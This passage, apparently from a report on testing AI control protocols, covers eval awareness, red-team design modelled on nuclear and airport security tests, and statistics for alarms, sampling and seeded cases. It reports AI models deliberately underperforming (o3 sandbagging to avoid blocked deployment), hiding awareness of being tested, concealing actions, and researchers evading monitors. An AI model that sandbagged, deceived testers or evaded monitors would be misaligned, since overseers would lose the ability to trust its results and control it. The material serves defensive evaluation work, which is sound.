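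The versions have to differ in a way the agent notices. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Adding invented colleagues and a longer email history may not reduce awareness when the scenario leaves an agent unsupervised with the master password and a motive to misuse it.

*Bounding eval awareness* proposes that human experts, with help from AI, explore both a test environment and a real one and try to tell them apart. They would also train a model on labelled records of those explorations, in case it could spot patterns they had missed. If neither the experts nor the trained model could tell the environments apart, an agent of roughly human-expert ability probably couldn't either. The method is expensive. According to the post, a model might also explore in ways that would not occur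 to a person, and the method is unlikely to work for agents far beyond human ability. A reader commented that an agent with a billion real sessions can wait for one that no tester could have faked.

### Assuming that the agent is hostile

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by ordering the agent to attack, as the company does in its simulated thefts. Since the intention to attack then comes from the testers, an agent that behaves well because it has spotted the test no longer misleads them about what it intends.

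The result still depends on the agent making a full effort. An agent with harmful aims might attack clumsily on purpose so that a weak protocol passes. A well-behaved agent might also attack half-heartedly, because its training discourages theft. Suppose the protocol would miss 20% of serious attempts, but half of the agent's attempts are so crude that the monitor catches all of them. The measured miss rate is then 10%, which just satisfies the company's claim.

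Models sometimes underperform on purpose. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, OpenAI's o3 model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. A version from late in the ability-focused part of its training misbehaved in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. The test gave the model an unusually clear reason to fail, but an agent ordered to attack the company's own safeguards may have a similar reason.

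A positive control can reveal whether an agent exploits weaknesses less often in tests than it could. The company could leave a gap in the protocol that it knows the agent can exploit, and count how often it does. Suppose the agent exploits the gap in 30 of 50 sessions. To measure independently what the agent can do, the company trains a copy of the model on examples of successful attacks, and the copy exploits the gap in 48 of 50. *Bounding eval awareness* argues that models of about expert level are unlikely to be able to resist this kind of training.

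If the agent held back equally in the main test, where the miss rate was 6%, the corrected figure would be 6% × 48/30, or 9.6%. This correction is rough. The training may have taught the copy a new skill instead of revealing an old one, which would make 9.6% too high. The agent could also exploit the obvious gaps and hold back on the subtle ones, which would make the figure too low. The company therefore needs gaps of varying difficulty that look no different from the rest of the test.

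Other comparisons take less work. The company could ask the same model to find and repair such gaps for its security team, which gives it less reason to fail. It could also compare the agent's attacks with those of human experts or older models. It is suspicious if a new model beats its predecessor at every kind of coding but does worse at theft. Still, a poor result does not prove deliberate failure, since METR found in early 2026 that agents really were much worse at stealth than at ordinary software work.

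The company could also reverse the incentive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a second version of the o3 test, in which a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. During training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to fail. The company could tell the agent in half of the sessions that a successful attack will lead to tighter restrictions, and in the other half that a failed attack will. If the agent succeeds much more often when told that failure will lead to restrictions, it is probably holding back in the other sessions. Equal success is weaker evidence that it isn't holding back, because the agent may believe neither statement.

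If the monitor is itself an AI model, it should be checked in the same way. A monitor that recognises simulated sessions might raise more alarms in them than in real use, so the measured miss rate would be too low even if the agent did its best.

### Proposed remedies

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, groups the possible remedies into three: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about evaluation in training, and suppressing awareness. The survey argues that awareness undermines the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless somebody mitigates it, and that policy can encourage and enable companies to do so. The first claim is fair for tests of how a model chooses to behave, but too strong for tests that order the model to attack, because the company can check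 the model's effort separately in those tests.

Some evidence supports limiting what models learn about evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues cite work suggesting that models trained on information about how evaluations work may behave more safely during them, even when they never mention being tested. A developer could filter this information out of the training data, but filtering would help less if an agent can search the web or work out from its surroundings that something is artificial.

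Suppression is the most contentious remedy because it may remove the signs of awareness without removing the awareness itself. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations during a test so that it behaved as it would in deployment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, warns that fixes risk making awareness "less visible rather than less prevalent". Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against internal detectors, may only teach it to avoid detection. The model that recognised tests with the sign § shows that this can happen, since its makers deliberately trained it to stop mentioning what it still recognised.

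The objection is much stronger against training than against a temporary adjustment. A developer that trains away the model's awareness of being tested changes the deployed model and may lose one of the few warnings it had. If the developer suppresses that awareness only during a test, the deployed model is unchanged and its reasoning is as readable as before. The result is useful if the adjusted agent attacks more successfully than the unadjusted one, but if the two do equally well, the adjustment may have missed the relevant signal.

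Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores next to the results of safety tests. For a control protocol, the most useful scores would be the recognition rates for simulated and real sessions, measured with the same questions. Outside testers can't currently measure the rate for real sessions well. Li and colleagues had to assemble their real-use records from public sources, and they doubt that these records match any one company's traffic. A rule giving auditors access to a sample of real sessions would fix this more directly than a rule requiring low rates of voiced awareness, which a developer could satisfy by training the model not to voice it.

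## Running a red-team exercise

An AI agent told to attack a company's protocol may hold back, but a security expert whom the company pays to defeat it has a strong incentive to try. A good red team can also find weaknesses that no scenario writer thought of. How much the company learns depends on how it sets up the exercise, so it should settle the main choices in writing before the team starts.

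### Authority, safety and scope

Someone with authority over every system the team might touch has to approve the exercise. The approval should list the systems off limits to the team, specify what the team must do if it comes across real customer data, and name a person who can halt the exercise at any hour. The team should try to steal fake records instead of real ones, and log its actions so the company can reverse them afterwards.

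The company still needs protection against real attacks during the exercise. American nuclear power plants have the same problem when mock attackers raid them under the supervision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the normal guards stay on duty and take no part, while a second guard force fights the attackers with simulated weapons. An AI company doesn't need a second team of reviewers. It could tell only two or three managers about the exercise. Reviewers who notice the red team would then respond as they would to a real attack, until one of those managers tells them otherwise.

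The scope of a red-team exercise should match the risks. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with hidden weapons and fake bombs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, compared one TSA office's tests with the agency's own list of threats. The list included 20 attacks through the faster lanes for passengers the TSA considers low-risk, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios used such a lane. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tested only its coding agents when its database agents had access to customer records.

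The company should also decide what happens if the first safeguard stops the team. In mock attacks on nuclear plants, the exercise ended as soon as the guards had beaten the attackers. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) points out that when this happened at the outer defences, inspectors learned nothing about the inner ones. The company could avoid this by adding a second part, in which the team starts from where it would be if the monitor had failed.

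### The team's knowledge, time and tools

The company's security claim covers an agent that has read the monitor's instructions, so the red team should be allowed to read them too. Otherwise the team would waste days discovering what an agent may already know. But if the team knows more than an agent could, it might find weaknesses that no agent could use. The company could run two teams, one with only an agent's view of the system and one that can also read the monitor's code and past alarms. If only the better-informed team succeeds, the protocol depends partly on secrecy, and the company should consider how long the extra information will stay secret.

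The red team's budget should specify people, working days and computing power. The team should also record when it finds each weakness, because a team that finds its first on day 12 would have reported nothing if the exercise had ended on day 10. If it was still finding one every few days when time ran out, there are probably more. If it found three in the first week and none in the next two, there may be none left, or the team may have run out of ideas.

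The attackers can be people, AI models or both. An automated team can start afresh hundreds of times at little cost. AI agents were poor at stealth in early 2026, which suggests that human experts were better attackers then, but this can change with each new model. The company can compare people and models by having both look for the same planted weaknesses. The two also work well together, because once a person has found a new attack, a program can repeat it with variations to measure how often it works.

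### Scoring, stopping and retesting

The NRC rated its 2025 exercises using four outcomes. An exercise was effective if the guards carried out their protective strategy successfully. It was marginal if the attackers destroyed some but not all of their target equipment, and ineffective if the strategy failed. An exercise was indeterminate if problems with the exercise itself made it impossible to tell who would have won.

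An AI company could use similar categories. It might rate an exercise effective if a reviewer stopped the team before any records left the company, marginal if the team got some of the records out, and ineffective if it got them all out. The result would be indeterminate if, say, the log of what left the company had failed. The company should not count an indeterminate result as a pass. It also needs competent referees. At one nuclear plant that GAO's auditors visited, the referees included volunteers with no background in security, and the NRC concluded that poor training was partly why the result was unclear.

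The team should normally continue until the deadline, because stopping at the first success would save money but could leave other weaknesses undiscovered. It should stop early if the reviewers learn that an exercise is under way, because it would then be testing people who expect an attack. One TSA office handles this by testing several checkpoints at once and leaving the airport after a single round, since it can't reliably stop the news from spreading.

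The company then has to repair what the team found, which can take longer than the exercise. From 2015, the same TSA office submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide repair process. The agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, and it sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO (2019) reported in June 2019 that the TSA had carried out GAO's recommendations or was doing so. A company can avoid some of this delay by choosing an owner and a deadline for repairs before it knows what needs repair.

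After the repairs, the company should retest, because results can change a lot between tests. At the nuclear plant with the untrained referees, some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in each of three mock attacks, and they may have reached their targets in two. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

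After the protocol is repaired, the original red team can quickly check whether its own attacks still work. But it will tend to focus on the parts of the protocol where it succeeded before, so the company also needs a new team that has seen neither the old attacks nor the repairs.

### What a success or a failure proves

If the team gets the invented records out, it has proved that the protocol has a weakness, at least for an attacker with the same knowledge, access and time. The company only has to rule out a scoring error, ideally by having someone else repeat the attack.

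The company claims that at most 10% of attempts will succeed, so a success by the red team does not always refute this. To check the claim, the company should recreate the team's attack in simulation and run it many times. If the attack works in 40% of the runs, the claim is false for any agent that knows the attack.

A failed campaign is harder to interpret, because the protocol may be strong or the team may be weak. Kaur expresses the problem with two rates. Let *q*₁ be the share of campaigns in which the team would beat a weak system, and *q*₀ the share in which it would beat a sound one. (A sound system has an acceptable level of risk, so a team may still beat it occasionally.) If *n* independent campaigns all fail,

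evidence that the system is sound, in bits = *n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

Each bit doubles the odds that the system is sound. The table shows three cases.

| Campaigns that beat a weak system | Campaigns that beat a sound system | Failed campaigns | Evidence | Odds of soundness multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

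In the top row, 90% of sound systems survive a campaign but only 10% of weak ones do, so survival is nine times as likely for a sound system. In the middle row, the survival rates are 15% and 10%, so each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is sound by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one in the top row. In the bottom row, the team does equally well against both kinds of system, so its failure gives the company no evidence about which kind it has.

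A red team might often beat sound systems because the organisers gave it passwords that no agent would have, or because the referees counted trivial lapses as successes. Its success rate against weak systems would not show whether either had happened. Kaur therefore argues that the value of a red team's results should be measured by discrimination, the difference between how the team does against weak systems and how it does against sound ones, rather than by its success rate.

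A red team that is good at telling weak systems from acceptable ones can replace much routine testing. If a weak system fails on 0.1% of a fixed list of requests and an acceptable one on 0.05%, about 4,400 requests without a failure would provide as much evidence as the single campaign in the table's top row. But Kaur chose the table's rates for illustration, and a company would have to estimate its own.

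The *n* in the formula counts whole campaigns, not the probes within them. Kaur counts a second campaign as a new trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. If the company's second team reads the first team's notes, it may do better work, but its failure will add less evidence than the formula suggests. The same is true of 500 automated runs that share a list of promising ideas. Teams that never communicate can also have the same blind spots, for example because their members trained at the same firm.

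### Testing the team with a positive control

The company can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control. It builds a copy of the protocol with a known weakness, doesn't tell the team about it, and sees whether the team finds a way through. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability, which could serve as positive controls in tests of models, but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that rate, nobody can say how much evidence of security a failed campaign provides.

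Campaigns are expensive, and ten three-week campaigns would keep one team busy for more than half a year, so the estimate of *q*₁ will be rough. If the team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against weakened copies, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. With *q*₀ at 10%, a failed campaign against the real protocol would multiply the odds that the protocol is sound by 9 if *q*₁ is 90%, but by only 2.3 if *q*₁ is 61%.

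A cheaper method is to plant several weaknesses in the copy that the team is already attacking. If the team finds four of the five planted weaknesses and no others, that is some evidence that the protocol has few real weaknesses of the same kind. If it finds none of the five, the company has learned that the team misses such weaknesses, but almost nothing about the protocol. The planted weaknesses have to be about as well hidden as real ones, as do the gaps that test an agent's effort.

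Estimating *q*₀ is harder, since it requires a protocol that is known to be sound. Kaur suggests using an upper limit instead. If the company is confident only that its team would beat a sound protocol in at most half of campaigns, and *q*₁ is 90%, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the protocol is sound by at least 5.

### Artificial conditions

A METR researcher defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors had no access to the researcher's preparations, which would have exposed the attack almost immediately.

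The exercise was good evidence about what would happen if an attacker's planning were hidden from the monitors, as it would be if the company stopped reading the agent's reasoning or if a future model could plan without writing anything down. It was much weaker evidence about what current models could do. A company that runs such an exercise should report both conclusions.

Other artificial conditions can make a protocol look either stronger or weaker than it is:

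| Condition in the exercise | How the protocol is likely to look |
|---|---|
| The team plans where the monitor can't read its notes | Weaker than against an agent that has to reason in writing |
| The team can read code that no agent can reach | Weaker |
| The reviewers know that an exercise is under way | Stronger |
| The team has three weeks, while agents run all year | Stronger |
| Some systems are off limits for safety reasons | Stronger, if an agent could attack through them |

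These effects don't reliably cancel out, so the company should test the most important ones separately. It could replace the human attackers with an AI model and run the exercise twice, once with the monitor reading the model's reasoning and once without. If the model succeeds in 2 of 20 campaigns when the monitor reads its reasoning and in 15 of 20 when it doesn't, the company knows how much its security depends on that reasoning staying readable.

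### Covert tests at airports

Airport tests are a rare chance to see how much the organisers can affect a result, because the TSA has had both local staff at each airport and visiting teams from headquarters run the same tests. If both groups test properly, screeners across the country should catch about the same share of hidden items in both sets of tests.

GAO compared the results of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In all three six-month periods, screeners at passenger checkpoints caught a larger share of the items in local tests than in headquarters tests, and the gap was larger than the TSA considered acceptable. The TSA had learned of the same problem in 2015, when screeners did worse in an outside contractor's tests than in local ones.

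The detection rates are classified. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* mentions extremely high failure rates in an earlier government test of how screeners used body scanners, but gives no figures.

GAO's auditors also watched some of the tests, and saw screeners pass every local one but fail many of the headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, which was the usual practice there. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the organisers always used the same bag. The difficulty also varied, because about 80 local teams had to buy some of the materials for their fake bombs themselves.

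For checked baggage, the local and headquarters results agreed. This may be because the screeners who inspect checked bags don't see who brought them, which would support the idea that leaked information caused the gap at the checkpoints. An AI company can leak information in similar ways, for example if its testers always use the same account or start every exercise on a Monday morning.

Local managers also had a reason to want high detection rates, because the TSA reported the local rates to the White House budget office as a performance measure. In 2018 the agency began judging managers partly on whether their local results matched those from headquarters tests, a standard they can't meet by making the local tests easier. The gap between local and headquarters results at the checkpoints had generally narrowed by early 2018 but was still too large. An AI company could copy the arrangement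 by having outsiders repeat a sample of its internal tests and rewarding its security team when the two sets of results agree, instead of for a low miss rate.

The TSA's other testing office has better safeguards against leaks. It tells the airport's security director about a test only just before it begins, gives its testers detailed cover stories, and doesn't let them return to the same airport within a set period. It also decides before testing which results to exclude, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient failure afterwards.

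### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In the nuclear exercises, attackers won less often when plants had strengthened their defenses beforehand. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined the reports on 80 evaluations from 1991 to 2001, each of which could include several mock attacks. Plants received up to 12 months' notice, and in at least 45 of the evaluations they had added guards or barriers, or given their guards extra training. The attackers won at least once in 10 of those 45 evaluations (22%), compared with 19 of the other 35 (54%).

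A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the plants chose how much to prepare, and those that prepared more may have been better run in the first place. The reports were also incomplete. They mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had involved more guards than the plant's security plan required, with an average increase of 80%.

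A nuclear plant that tightens security for a red-team exercise could relax it as soon as the inspectors leave, so the result might apply to a defence that existed for only a few days. An AI company would have the same problem if it brought in extra reviewers for the week of the exercise. The US Energy Department, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, has a good remedy. It lets sites improve their security for an exercise but requires them to make the improvements permanent, and inspectors return to check.

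The attackers included off-duty guards and plant managers, none of whom had training in how terrorists attack, and some had an interest in seeing the plant win. Most carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the referees couldn't tell when anyone had fired or whether the shot had hit.

In 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a tougher programme of mock attacks on nuclear plants, with trained attackers and laser equipment to record hits. Plants still received 8 to 12 weeks' notice. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office watched three inspections and saw other ways for information to leak. Attacks followed the same daily schedule and typically began soon after the agreed start time. During a safety check, an employee made gestures that might have revealed the targets. The NRC says it gives notice for safety and logistical reasons, and because each plant has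 to coordinate two sets of guards. An AI company has fewer such reasons, so it could tell its security staff only that an exercise will take place sometime in the next six months.

Plants have done much better under the new programme. Before 2001 they failed 36% of evaluations, each of which could include several attacks. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at nuclear plants and one fuel facility, during 18 inspections. Thirty exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Because the older evaluations could include several attacks, their failure rate should be compared with the share of inspections that included an ineffective exercise, which was at most 11%, and not with the 6% of exercises that were ineffective. Much of the improvement is probably real, since the attackers had also become more capable.

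The industry has kept some influence over the tests, however. According to the NRC, plants can challenge parts of a scenario that they consider unrealistic, and industry bodies manage the two teams of mock attackers, while NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee them. The exercises are still worth running because, by the NRC's account, they continue to reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't easily see in a plant's written plans.

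*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the NRC's commissioners decided in April 2026 to give plants a larger role in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running its own exercises and observe one that the plant runs. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, had advised running two exercises per inspection because a single one might end quickly or test only one narrow route, but the commissioners chose to keep one. The industry is also developing a scoring method that would limit how complex a scenario can be (King, 2026).

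The NRC will also stop labelling exercises as effective or ineffective. NRC official Jeremy Groom told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that without these labels both sides concentrate on learning instead of winning, and that the plants' knowledge of their own buildings will make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC (2026) says it will keep the power to review and approve scenarios.

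The main objection is that plants will be testing themselves. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) argues that this gives them too many opportunities to make sure the defenders win. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also describes an earlier attempt to weaken the tests. By 1998, 27 of the 57 plants that had faced mock attacks had failed. The industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did, restoring it only after some of its staff took their concerns to the press.

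Groom's argument is good for exercises meant only to find and repair weaknesses, but poor for exercises meant to test a security claim, because someone then has to judge whether the defence worked. The airport results also give reason to doubt tests that people run on their own workplace. An AI company should use its engineers' knowledge when it designs an exercise, but outsiders should choose the targets, carry out the attacks and score them. Their pay shouldn't depend on the protocol passing, and ideally they would be free to publish their findings.

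### Stronger attackers and narrow repairs

A red team can show only what people or models with its abilities can do. The off-duty guards who targeted nuclear plants in mock attacks had trained only to defend them, and the engineers who built a monitor may find it similarly hard to attack. Hiring specialists helps, but a future model may have abilities that no one on the team has, or may notice patterns in the monitor's behaviour across thousands of sessions that no person would have time to read.

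The company can look for signs that a new model is better than the human red team at finding weaknesses by testing both on the same planted weaknesses. Suppose the team found six out of ten and the new model finds nine, including all four that the team missed. The team's earlier failure to defeat the protocol is then poor evidence that the new model would also fail, and the company should run the exercise again with the model as the attacker. If the model finds fewer than the team did, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may be deliberately underperforming.

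Two independent teams can also provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds eight, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about half of all the weaknesses, its six imply a total of about 12. The teams found ten between them, so about two remain. This estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easiest weaknesses and miss the hardest.

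Repairs may work only against the attacks that prompted them. After 2001, American nuclear plants rebuilt their defences around the NRC's official description of the threat, and GAO concluded that their ability to stop an attack depended essentially on how closely it resembled that description. NRC staff had judged that terrorists could plausibly use two weapons that the final description omitted. The commissioners left them out after considering what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. Exercises based on the description therefore could not test a plant's defences against either weapon.

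An AI company can test whether repairs are too narrow by withholding some of the red team's attacks from the engineers, just as it can test a monitor on a family of thefts that wasn't used to adjust it. If the red team finds ten attacks, the company could describe seven to the engineers and use the other three to test the result. This would leave three known weaknesses unrepaired in the meantime, so the company should make the repairs on a copy of the protocol, limit the delay to a few days, and block the three attacks in the live system by other means, such as holding the relevant actions for human approval.

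## Gathering evidence from live use

A red team works for a few weeks, while the company's agents run all year. Records from live use show how the agents behave outside arranged tests. Reviewers can check the alarms, read random sessions, and count how many harmless imitations of attacks the protocol catches. When something goes wrong, investigators can also work out what happened and why the protocol didn't prevent it.

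### Reviewing alarms

An alarm marks a session for review but doesn't prove that the AI attempted anything harmful. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Once reviewers have read a month's alarms, the company knows what share of them were true. The number of harmful attempts they confirm is a minimum for that month, and the company can't set a maximum because the monitor may have missed others.

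IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI reviewed alarms internally for five months, covering tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alarms, many of them because of OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, plus some that nobody had reported.

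Comparing alarms with employee reports takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is weak evidence about concealed attempts, because an agent that hid its actions well enough to fool the monitor would probably have fooled employees too. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

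The reviewers' verdicts also need checking. If they read 1,000 alarms and confirm 9, a second reviewer could reread 200 of the 991 they dismissed. Finding 2 real attempts among those 200 would suggest about 10 among all the dismissed alarms, more than the first reviewers confirmed. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to more than 30.

A monitor can also raise fewer alarms because it has less information to work with. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

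Users' reactions can also point reviewers to problems. OpenAI had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user had become unhappy, and found that the assistant was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in these conversations. Reviewers who start with them will find more faults per hour, but mostly faults that bothered users. If an agent finishes the job and then secretly copies a database, the user has no reason to be annoyed.

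### Reading random samples

Reading randomly chosen sessions covers those that looked fine to both the monitor and the user, but a clean sample rules out much less than people tend to expect. Suppose the company's reviewers read their 2,000 random sessions and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the upper confidence bound on the share of bad sessions is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so the month's 200,000 sessions could still include about 300 bad ones.

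To lower the bound to 10 bad sessions, the reviewers would have to read about 52,000 sessions a month. At four minutes per session, that would take 21 people working full time.

Reading 1% of sessions every month becomes more informative over time. If the reviewers find nothing for a year, the bound on bad sessions for the whole year is still about 300, or an average of 25 a month. The yearly bound holds even if all the bad sessions fell in one month, because each had the same 1% chance of being read.

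The company can also sample more heavily from its weak spot, database maintenance, which accounts for 10,000 of its sessions each month. If the reviewers read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 190,000, and find nothing bad, the upper bound on bad maintenance sessions is 28. The bound for all other sessions rises to nearly 570, which is acceptable if an agent is much more likely to succeed during maintenance.

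All these bounds assume that a reviewer who reads a bad session will recognise it. If reviewers recognise only half, the bound of 300 becomes 600, and at four minutes a session they may recognise less than half of well-hidden sabotage. Thefts spread over many sessions are even harder to recognise. If a theft takes 200 sessions, the reviewers have an 87% chance of reading at least one of them, but what they read will look like ordinary work. The company should therefore spend some of its reading time on a few randomly chosen accounts, reviewing everything that agents did with them for a month.

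### Comparing two monitors

When a company runs two monitors on the same sessions, it can estimate how many attempts both missed, in the same way as it can for two red teams. If the first finds 60 true cases and the second finds 50, with 30 in common, the calculation is:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 80, so about 20 went undetected. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 15 either way.

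The important assumption is that the second monitor is no more likely to catch a case the first caught than one the first missed. In practice, both monitors tend to catch clumsy attempts and miss subtle ones. The table shows the effect when the true number of attempts is 200.

| | Attempts | Found by the first monitor | Found by the second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
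| Subtle | 150 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | 37 |

Each monitor finds as many cases as before, but they now have 37 in common, so the estimate falls to 60 × 50 / 37, or about 81. The monitors overlap mainly because both are good at detecting the clumsy attempts, but under the formula this overlap implies that few cases are left. Attempts that neither monitor can detect don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be about 81 if there were another 500 of them.

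The comparison with employee reports at OpenAI is an extreme case. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed cases.

The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor watches email and the other watches uploads, they will have few cases in common even if together they catch nearly everything. The company should therefore treat the estimate as a likely minimum only when its monitors look for the same kinds of harm.

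Reading a random sample of sessions can replace the second monitor, because the sample doesn't favour the easy cases. The monitor's catch rate is then the share of bad sessions in the sample that it had also flagged. This works well for common faults, but if a type of attempt occurs 10 times a month, a 1% sample would include one only about every ten months.

### Placing seeded cases

Seeded cases avoid this shortage because the company decides how many to add. Airports have long used threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The airport knows which images it added, so it can calculate a miss rate, which it could hardly do from the very few real bombs.

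The added pictures also change how screeners behave. People searching for something very rare are less likely to report it when it appears. The pictures make threats seem more common and give screeners regular feedback. This is good for security, but the measured miss rate then applies to screeners who regularly see fake threats.

The company's reviewers would probably react the same way. With 9 true alarms among 1,009, they find something in one alarm in 112. If the company adds 60 seeded cases and the monitor flags 54 of them, the reviewers find something in one alarm in 17, and may well read more carefully. The company should then keep adding seeded cases, because the miss rate could rise if it stops.

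*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* examines whether airports can use these records to judge individual screeners. It strongly recommends pooling results until there are enough for statistical analysis. It also recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find, and notes that difficulty depends on the item's angle, what overlaps it and how complex the bag is. The company would have the same problem with small samples when judging individual reviewers. If its protocol misses 6 of 60 seeded cases, the miss rate is 10%, with an upper confidence bound of 19%. For a reviewer who missed one of five, the upper bound would be 66%.

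Seeded cases may also be recognisable as fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some projected images look artificial, and they tested security officers on images from an international airport to see how this affects detection. A screener who learned to spot the fakes would score well without being any better at finding bombs. An AI monitor might notice patterns that no person would, so the company should check whether another model can tell the seeded cases from real sessions.

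The closest precedent for AI agents is American research on insider threats, which are employees who misuse the access that comes with their jobs. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) used real records of about 5,500 people's computer activity, with around 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team invented scenarios based on known insider attacks and added the actions to the records of people whose normal work fit the scenario. The additions affected about 0.2% of the users and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). Each month, the researchers learned which actions had been added only after they had produced their results.

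Their detectors achieved an AUROC of up to 0.979, which is close to perfect. Seeded activity made up about 5% of the 50 user-days that looked most suspicious, 65 times its 0.08% share of the records as a whole. An analyst who read all 50 would still have found only two or three seeded cases.

Senator and colleagues treated all the real activity as innocent because malicious insiders are so rare. This assumption doesn't affect the measurement of misses, which depends only on the seeded cases. In live use it would be dangerous, because the company would record an alert about a real thief as a false alarm.

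In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues went further by testing a detector on scenarios its developers had neither seen nor thought of. It detected a large variety of them over eight months of real activity. The company should likewise have someone outside the monitoring team write its seeded cases.

That person would write records of agents stealing invented customer files, insert them among the real sessions and keep the answer key. Reviewers should give their verdict before they learn whether a case was real, so that they never dismiss a real theft as a drill. A manager with the key also has to be able to stop the response before anyone shuts down a service or calls customers about a theft that didn't happen. Inserted records test the monitor and the reviewers, but not the restrictions, because no agent attempts anything. To test the restrictions as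 well, the company would have to run an agent against fake files on its live network.

Seeded cases also make a month without a true alarm more informative. If the protocol catches 90% of them, and real attempts are equally easy to catch, two independent attempts would both escape only 1% of the time. Such a month then suggests that there was at most one attempt, whereas random reading leaves 300 bad sessions possible. This conclusion depends on how closely the seeded cases resemble real attempts. If the protocol catches only 10% of a careful agent's attempts, 28 could have escaped that month.

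### What a collection of incidents can tell

Real incidents can reveal attacks that nobody thought to seed. METR's catalogue of 44 agent incidents includes 18 from its own tests of AI models, 24 from public documents and 2 that companies shared privately. In 25 of the 44, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

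A single well-documented incident proves that a kind of misbehavior can happen, and a tester can turn it into a new family of simulated attacks. But the catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR did not select the incidents to be representative. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, an AI agent searched published documents, and METR included every incident that came with enough detail.

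Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google or Meta. Anthropic probably accounts for most of them because it published more detailed descriptions, not because its agents misbehave more often. The absence of cases from Google and Meta is also not evidence that their agents never misbehave.

To turn a count into a rate, the company needs two more numbers:

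rate = incidents found / (share of incidents that people find × number of sessions)

Four known incidents in 2 million sessions could mean a true rate of 2.5 incidents per million sessions if people find 80% of all incidents, or 100 per million if they find 2%. The company can estimate the share found only with a method such as seeding, and the estimate will cover only the kinds of incident it seeded.

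Counts from different periods are also hard to compare. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys 109 incidents added to the public AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, not all of which happened in those months. A rise in such a count may only mean that the editors processed more reports.

### Limited use of a new model

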